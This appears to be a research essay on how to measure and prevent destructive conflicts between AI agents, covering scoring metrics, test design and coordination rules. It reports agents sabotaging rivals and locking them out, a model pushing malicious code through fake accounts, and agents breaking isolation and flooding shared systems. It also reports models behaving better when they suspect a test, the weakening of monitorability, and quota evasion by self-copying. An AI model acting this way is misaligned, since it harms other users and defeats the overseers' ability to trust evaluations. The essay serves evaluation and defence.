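**Joint gain lost.** Let *V* be what the parties earned between them, *V\** the most they could have earned by settling at once, and *D* what they would have earned by fighting to the end. Then

share of joint gain lost = (*V\** − *V*) / (*V\** − *D*)

The share of the joint gain lost to conflict is 0 if the agents settle immediately and 1 if they never do. It doesn't measure how the payoffs are divided. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players together get 6 a round from cooperating, 2 from fighting and 5 when one exploits the other. If one agent exploits the other in every round, the pair loses only a quarter of the joint gain (1 point out of 4 each round), but the exploited agent's principal gets nothing.

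**Time to settlement** has to include the runs that never settle. If 60 of 120 runs settle after one hour and researchers stop the rest after four, averaging only the settled runs gives one hour. Counting each unsettled run as four hours gives (60 × 1 + 60 × 4) / 120, or 2.5 hours, which is still too low because those fights would have continued. Where lockouts are possible, it makes sense to record both when the attacks stopped and when everyone had access again.

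**Exploitability.** Let *uⱼ* be what rival *j* earns against the agent, and *s* what that rival would have earned by keeping the peace. Then

exploitability = the largest *uⱼ* − *s* among all rivals tested, or 0 if none is positive

**Harm to outsiders** is what outsiders would have had if the agents had behaved lawfully, minus what they got. In the earlier example of a price floor of 15, the harm is 500.

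Among the cases in which an agent should have carried on, the rate of **wrong exits** is the share in which it quit.

### Three agents, six rankings

How well an agent appears to de-escalate can depend heavily on the measure, as an example with three invented agents shows. The yielder never attacks, and the fighter always attacks. The reciprocator does not attack in the first two rounds, then copies its rival's last move. Each agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three rivals. The confused rival attacks in the first round and then copies the agent's last move, the hostile rival always attacks, and the meek rival never attacks.

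Suppose also that every attack by either side takes one point from a third team. The hostile rival is an intruder that the agent is supposed to keep out, so any round in which the agent does not attack it counts as a wrong exit. The table averages over the three rivals, except in the rows for exploitability and wrong exits.

| | Yielder | Fighter | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points per game | 19.0 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
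| Joint gain lost | 9% | 75% | 29% |
| Rounds until attacks end | 3.7 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Exploitability (points per game) | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the third team | 3.7 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| Wrong exits | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The yielder does best on joint gain and harm to the third team, while the fighter does best on its own points, exploitability and wrong exits. The reciprocator is probably the agent most people would want, but its best result is a tie with the yielder on how long attacks last. A leaderboard that ranked agents on any one of these measures would give developers little reason to build the reciprocator.

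The choice of rivals matters as much. The fighter earns the most points only because it earns 50 against the meek rival. Without that rival, the reciprocator averages 17.5, the yielder 13.5 and the fighter 10. If confused and hostile rivals are equally common, the fighter outscores the reciprocator when more than about 27 per cent of all rivals are meek. The ranking on harm to outsiders could also reverse if the "attacks" were price cuts, because the outsiders would then be customers, who would be better off with the fighter.

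Testing against a fixed set of rivals can also understate how exploitable an agent is. None of these three gains more than 2 points from the reciprocator. A rival designed to exploit it would attack in the first round, cooperate for eight rounds and attack again in the last, when the reciprocator can no longer retaliate. That rival would finish with 34 points, 4 more than it would get from ten peaceful rounds. Researchers could look for such weaknesses by freezing the agent and training a new rival against it.

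### False alarms

Destructive conflicts are probably a small share of the encounters between agents, so even an agent that recognizes them well will mostly be wrong when it thinks it has found one. Suppose 20 encounters out of 1,000 are destructive. An agent that spots 90 per cent of these, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980, makes 18 right exits and 98 wrong ones. If *r* is the share of encounters that are destructive, *d* the share of those that the agent spots and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

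share of exits that are right = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

which here is about 16 per cent. In a test where half the encounters were destructive, the same agent would be right 90 per cent of the time. In a test made up entirely of conflicts, like Anthropic's shared server, it couldn't make this kind of mistake at all. And if only one encounter in 10,000 were destructive, it would make about 1,100 wrong exits for every right one.

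Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the principal loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose a principal loses 100 from an unchecked conflict and 20 from a wrong exit. Leaving at every alarm saves 1,800 but loses 1,960, so the principal would be better off with an agent that ignored every alarm. Now suppose that before leaving, the agent spends 1 on a second check that is as accurate as the first, such as finding out who owns the program that changed its files. It then makes about 16 right exits and 10 wrong ones. After subtracting the 116 spent on checks, the principal is about 1,300 better off than with an agent that never exits. The second check has to use new evidence, because an agent that rereads the same log will tend to repeat its mistake.

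False-alarm rates this low take many runs to measure. If an agent makes no wrong exits in 120 harmless encounters, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 per cent. At that rate it would make about 25 wrong exits in the example above, more than its 18 right ones. Ruling out a rate above 0.5 per cent takes about 600 harmless encounters with no wrong exits.

### What existing tests vary

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, places trained agents in small game worlds with partners they have never met. It varies the worlds and the partners, some of whom start out uncooperative, so it is a good test of whether social skills carry over to strangers. However, the score is the average reward of the agents under test, so an agent can score well by bullying its partners. The agents also only play games and can't write to a rival or call for a human.

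Language-model agents can do both. In the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, entrants designed agents to act in text-based stories. The agents haggled over prices, decided whether to join a strike, or negotiated between villages that faced a common threat. The organizers varied the story and the other characters. The characters' interests clash, but the agents usually start by trying to make a deal, before anyone has done damage.

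GovSim, published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, has five language-model agents share a resource such as a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to 100 tonnes, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they take 60 a month, the stock falls to 80 the next month and 40 the month after, which is too little for another catch of 60. The best model of the time sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The researchers varied the model, the resource and whether the agents could talk, and in one version a greedy newcomer joined a group that had been cooperating. But the lake starts full. Starting it at 40 tonnes, with a record of who had overfished, would come closer to testing whether agents can recover from overfishing.

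Anderson wrote in August 2026 that current evaluations don't measure how agents tend to behave in groups. The only multi-agent tests Anderson found in developers' system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports tests of teamwork. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. A team of ten answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent, and worked 5.9 times as fast as one agent with a large budget. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its code, and a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Anthropic varied the number of agents and how they were organized, and measured accuracy, speed and cost. All the agents in a team had the same goal, so they had no conflict to leave. If they had overwritten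 one another's work, the results would have shown only a slower and more expensive run.

Anthropic's shared-server experiment has come closest to testing exit, but its agents began without knowing about one another. Each model had to get into a conflict before it could exit one, so different models faced different conflicts. A model that wrote cruder malware, for example, also had less to clean up.

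### Models that suspect a test

All these results are hard to interpret if the model guesses that the situation isn't real. In November 2026, Andon Labs described a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine for a simulated year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model remembered the paper behind the test, including that every product had a preset reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and thought customer complaints were exam questions. It ordered in quantities too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

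Some of those suspicions were correct, because the published description says suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt. But the suspicions make the model's behaviour towards others much less informative. If an agent lets a rival win because it thinks the rival is a script, researchers learn little about how it would treat a real rival.

Suspicion is common in other tests too. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge how often the belief that it was in a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of behavioural audits for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to cheema, there is no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

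Researchers can measure that effect by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. peralice gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, and in some runs added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one unusual task. If suspecting a test affects truces in the same way, a model could make peace in nearly every test but much less often in real use.

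A model that suspects a test can also behave worse than it otherwise would. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, thinking about being tested made a model less likely to act covertly. In later work at Google DeepMind, Gemini behaved worse when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is fake. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model might behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real.

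Experts looking at the same models can disagree about why their behavior improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their investigations of the July incident. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

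Reading a model's reasoning could help settle such questions, but this may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that overseers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In a test of de-escalation, noticing the conflict is the step that would become hardest to measure, because a model can notice a conflict without doing anything visible about it. The other four steps leave traces in files and messages.

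Andon Labs has responded by giving agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of one of the company's talks describes the problem as uncertainty about whether a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or how it acts when it believes nobody can get hurt. Using real businesses removes much of that doubt, but researchers could not responsibly start hundreds of sabotage campaigns in real companies to see how they end.

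### A test that starts in the middle of a fight

A better test could start every model from the same saved copy of a shared server, taken an hour into a fight. The agent would find its work damaged, and logs and notes would show that it had damaged a rival's work too. But a model might not treat attacks it never made as its own, so researchers should also let some fights develop naturally and check that the results are similar.

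Each model would go through 1,000 encounters, and the agent wouldn't know which kind it was in.

| Encounters | What the agent faces | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Files changed by a scheduled clean-up or a colleague's bug fix | Find out why and carry on |
| 100 | A colleague's agent with a conflicting instruction | Stop, repair the damage and refer the dispute |
| 100 | A rival that takes every concession and asks for more | Stop attacking, protect its work and concede little |
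| 100 | An intruder | Keep it out and report it |
| 100 | A rival seller cutting prices | Change its own plans without agreeing on prices |

Tests should include both confused and hostile rivals, so that a developer can't improve the results just by making the agent more trusting or more suspicious. Some rivals should run on models from other companies, since copies of one model may agree unusually easily. The agent should be able to write to its rival, stop even if the rival doesn't, or ask a human. The human should answer after 20 minutes in most runs and not at all in the others, because an agent that behaves well only when help arrives could keep fighting for hours if nobody answers.

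Researchers could measure each step separately. To test whether the agent had noticed the conflict, they could pause the run, copy the agent and ask the copy who is changing the files and why, which leaves the original undisturbed. They could check the server's log to see whether the agent had stopped attacking and shut down its scripts. They could then compare the current files with the saved copy of the files to measure how much damage the agent had repaired, and compare its final message with the log to check whether it had told its principal the truth.

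Developers shouldn't average the results into one score, because a high truce rate could then offset price fixing. They could set limits that every model must meet, such as no price agreements, no more than 0.5 per cent wrong exits in the harmless encounters, and a cap on what a specially trained rival can extract. Among the models that pass, the best would be the one that loses the least joint gain. Developers could use the false-alarm formula to estimate how the agent would perform where conflicts are much rarer than in the test.

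Researchers would run every encounter in two versions, one as it stands and one with peralice's sentence added. That makes 2,000 runs per model, about 17 times as many as Anthropic did, though most of the harmless ones would be short. With 100 runs of each version, researchers could only just detect a fall in the exit rate from 90 to 80 per cent, so they would need more runs to detect smaller effects. A small difference between versions wouldn't prove that the model believed the unlabelled one was real, since it might have suspected a test in both. Researchers should also keep the details private, because Fable 5.2 recognized a test from its published paper.

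The best check on these test results would come from agents' ordinary work. Companies that monitor their own agents could find accidental encounters in their logs, such as two agents started in the same directory, and apply the same measures to them. If a model exited 95 per cent of conflicts in the test but only 60 per cent at work, the developer should treat 60 per cent as the better estimate of how the model behaves in use.

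## Could shared rules and infrastructure prevent these conflicts without training?

Shared rules can prevent many of these conflicts without changing the agents, but only where someone can enforce them. For example, two drivers who want the same parking space seldom fight over it, even if both are selfish, because everyone accepts that the first to arrive gets it and a fight could land them in court.

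*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies this idea to AI. Property rights make theft less rewarding than trade without making people less greedy. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that once agents are good strategists, alignment can't depend on what happens inside them. An agent could keep any goals, even a preference for deception, as long as outside rules made misconduct unprofitable.

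The penalties may have to be large. If sabotage is worth 10 to an agent and the system catches one saboteur in ten, the penalty must be more than 100 to deter it. If the system catches only one in a hundred, the penalty must be more than 1,000. The agent must also have something to lose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) points out that agents are easy to copy, replace or reconfigure, which weakens both reputation and sanctions. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the people or organizations that operate agents accountable, using records of what each agent did.

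Anthropic takes a middle position. It argues that markets, reputation and courts change people's incentives so that misplaced trust or suspicion comes to light, rather than making people better judges of whom to trust. Agents don't yet have a reputation to protect, a place to take grievances, or peers that remember their past behavior. Anthropic calls for building environments that put social pressure on agents, as evolution did on people, and for redesigning shared computing systems for users that can copy and improve themselves. The first would presumably include training.

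### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment had no such system and no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the queue with automated requests. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the queue accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the queue could have handled without the flood, so we can't tell how much work the agents lost.

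A simplified version shows why each agent would do this. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has a free slot. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting the slot. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of the 39 requests, and its chance rises to 77 per cent. If all ten do the same, each agent's chance returns to 10 per cent, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

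Now suppose the system keeps only one request per agent. An agent has a 10 per cent chance however often it asks, so even a purely selfish agent gains nothing by flooding the system. If agents could also see their place in a queue, they wouldn't need to keep checking.

An agent could get around the quota by copying itself. With nine copies, it would hold 10 of the 19 places and get the slot 53 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the system would have to count requests per user or company, which is another reason to tie agents to identifiable operators.

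Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. A quota doesn't depend on either, because the system enforces it.

### Locks and ownership

The simplest rule for a disputed file is a lock, which lets only one agent change it at a time. The others can't overwrite that agent's work, so they have to wait or do something else.

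In practice, agents can be bad at using locks. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor had agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file. The agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, and tried to lock or unlock the file when the rules didn't allow it. Twenty agents got as much done as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes, so none of them took on the difficult parts of the project.

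Locks that expire automatically would have solved the problem of agents forgetting to release them, but agents would still have had to wait. Locks can also cause deadlock, where two agents each hold a file the other needs and neither releases it. *DPBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on a classic version of this problem. When only one agent acted at a time, four of the six agents tested never deadlocked, although there were so few trials that their true deadlock rate could be as high as 16 per cent. But taking turns is slow, and people often use many agents to save time.

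Cursor had more success with clear ownership. Planning agents divided up the project, and each worker got one task and its own copy of the code. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that for a later system, Cursor wrote its own version control software, which records and combines changes, because the usual tools couldn't keep up with a peak of about 1,000 changes a second. That software includes some of the rules for handling collisions. Even so, two planners that didn't know about each other sometimes designed the same feature in different ways. A lock wouldn't prevent that if the planners were working in different files.

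### Mediators and contracts

Cursor's agents were all working on the same project, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could produce cooperation between agents when each was playing to maximise its own points. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas under different arrangements. In the table, 0 per cent means the average result was the same as if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means it was the same as if everyone had cooperated.

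| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No added rules | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of their past games and their partners' | 23% |
| New partners, with a record of their own past games only | 32% |
| The same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A contract | 80% |

The mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. Suppose two agents, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the mediator cooperates if both use it but defects if only one does. When B uses the mediator, A gets 3 by using it too and 1 by defecting on its own. When B doesn't use it, A does as well with the mediator as it would by defecting. So A never does worse by using it, even if it doesn't trust B.

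A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 3 to the victim. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 5, while cooperating yields 3 whatever the other agent does, so a selfish agent does better by cooperating. In the experiment, the agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

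Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A public record of good behaviour may therefore encourage less cooperation among these agents than among people. The contracts worked best, but the game guaranteed payment, and real agents would need someone to enforce it.

### Two agents and a power grid

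Agents can also settle each dispute separately, without a rule that determines the winner in advance. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on a simulated power grid. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to agree on how to run diesel generators and batteries during an hour when electricity was expensive. The cost agent aimed to run the generators and drain the batteries, while the resilience agent aimed to save the fuel and charge the batteries for an emergency.

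In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers until they agreed. With a mediator, each agent sent its proposal to a third agent, which suggested a compromise that gave more weight to the more flexible side. The two agents then revised their proposals and repeated the process.

The third method followed the same steps, but an ordinary program calculated the compromise. The program started with the average of the two requests and used a weighted average in later rounds. Each agent's weight was the distance between its first request and the latest compromise, divided by the distance between its current request and that compromise. If the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, the last compromise took effect.

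For example, suppose one agent wants a setting of 0 and the other wants 20, so the first compromise is 10. The first agent then moves to 4 and the second only to 18. A plain average would now be 11, which would penalize the first agent for conceding more. Weighting the first agent's position by 10/6 and the second's by 10/8 keeps the compromise at 10.

The researchers ran 20 trials. In the table, 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 the worst.

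| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, partly because the cost agent gave up diesel power, which it weighted less than the batteries. Direct negotiation reached the Pareto frontier, but its terms varied widely between trials. Poudel and colleagues report that more structure made deals more consistent and fairer but less efficient. But the averages don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the agents is 0.12 with the mediator and 0.07 with each of the other two methods.

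In one trial of the fixed procedure, the agents never agreed, because the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge. They didn't fight over it. Neither agent controlled the equipment directly, since every request passed through a system that set the final values. On Anthropic's shared server, by contrast, each agent could put its own version into operation and remove the others'. The grid agents were also instructed to compromise, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would work with an agent determined to win.

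### When one party wants to fight

A simulation of legal mediation suggests that such an agent can defeat a procedure that depends on consent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, took 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and had language models play the parties and the mediator. Each mediation had five stages:

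1. The mediator and the parties read a summary of the dispute.
2. They introduced themselves, and the parties stated their claims.
3. The mediator received the established facts and drafted a solution.
4. Everyone discussed the draft for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator gave a final solution, which each party could accept or reject.

A mediation succeeded only if every party accepted. The researchers varied how they told the parties to behave.

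| Instructed behaviour | Success if one party follows it | Success if all parties do |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 82% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

The procedure was the same in every row, so the differences came from the parties. Most mediations failed when even one party was combative. More rounds of discussion helped only slightly. When the researchers rewrote the disputes to include or emphasize misconduct, such as deception, the success rate fell to 36 per cent. This suggests that mediation may work poorly between agents that have already sabotaged each other.

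These agents were playing people in a dispute, and the mediator couldn't impose a solution. A judge could have ended every case, as the ten-round limit did on the power grid. The results are therefore stronger evidence against voluntary mediation than against rules in general.

### How Anthropic kept its agents apart

The surest way to keep agents from interfering with one another may be to give them as little as possible to fight over. Anthropic did this when dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

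According to Martin, the solution was a platform that divided the proof into small statements and linked each one to the statements it depended on. An agent could ask which statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents could work at the same time without editing one another's text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

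Sharing a machine caused problems even for agents with a common goal. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the later run with 1,000 agents, it therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine and its own copy of the project.

The 1,000 agents claimed tasks in a shared database that could handle simultaneous changes. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, and a grader checked each proof submitted to the shared version. The team finished in 28.7 hours. Martin doesn't report a run without these arrangements, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

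Giving agents separate copies suits work that is easy to divide. In the dispute on the shared server, only one language could be chosen. Separate copies would have protected each agent's work until someone chose a version, but they wouldn't have settled the dispute.

### Where rules are not enough

Rules work best inside one organization, where the owner can set quotas, decide who may change which files, and settle any remaining disputes. Nobody has that authority between companies. A contract helps only if someone enforces it, and a lawsuit can take months, while agents can do their damage in minutes. Without enforcement, either company could abandon the arrangement once it stopped being useful. A marketplace could help by holding deposits from both sides and taking money from whoever broke the rules, but only if both sides joined.

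Rules also fail if agents can change or evade them. On Anthropic's shared server, every agent had root access, so the controls meant to protect users became a way to lock rivals out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, yet Törnberg reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping the controls on a machine the agents can't reach. But some agents, such as those that administer a server or remove intruders, need extensive powers to do their jobs.

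Other disputes arise because nobody foresaw them. A limit on requests doesn't stop agents from filling a disk. A company may plan to give every agent its own directory and then mistakenly start several in the same one, as happened with Anthropic's mathematics agents.

Agents can write their own rules, but the rules may come too late. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in Minecraft, told to build a thriving civilization. In 90 seconds, they cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. They set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, but spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food. The experiment had no comparison group without rules, so the rules may still have helped.

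Training therefore matters most for agents that deal with other companies' agents, agents powerful enough to override the rules, and agents in situations that no rule covers. It also matters where a procedure depends on consent, because a combative agent can make mediation fail. Good infrastructure could make the training easier. If a system freezes disputed files and calls a human whenever an agent asks, the agent only has to learn to recognize the dispute, stop and ask, rather than negotiate a safe truce with an unfamiliar agent.
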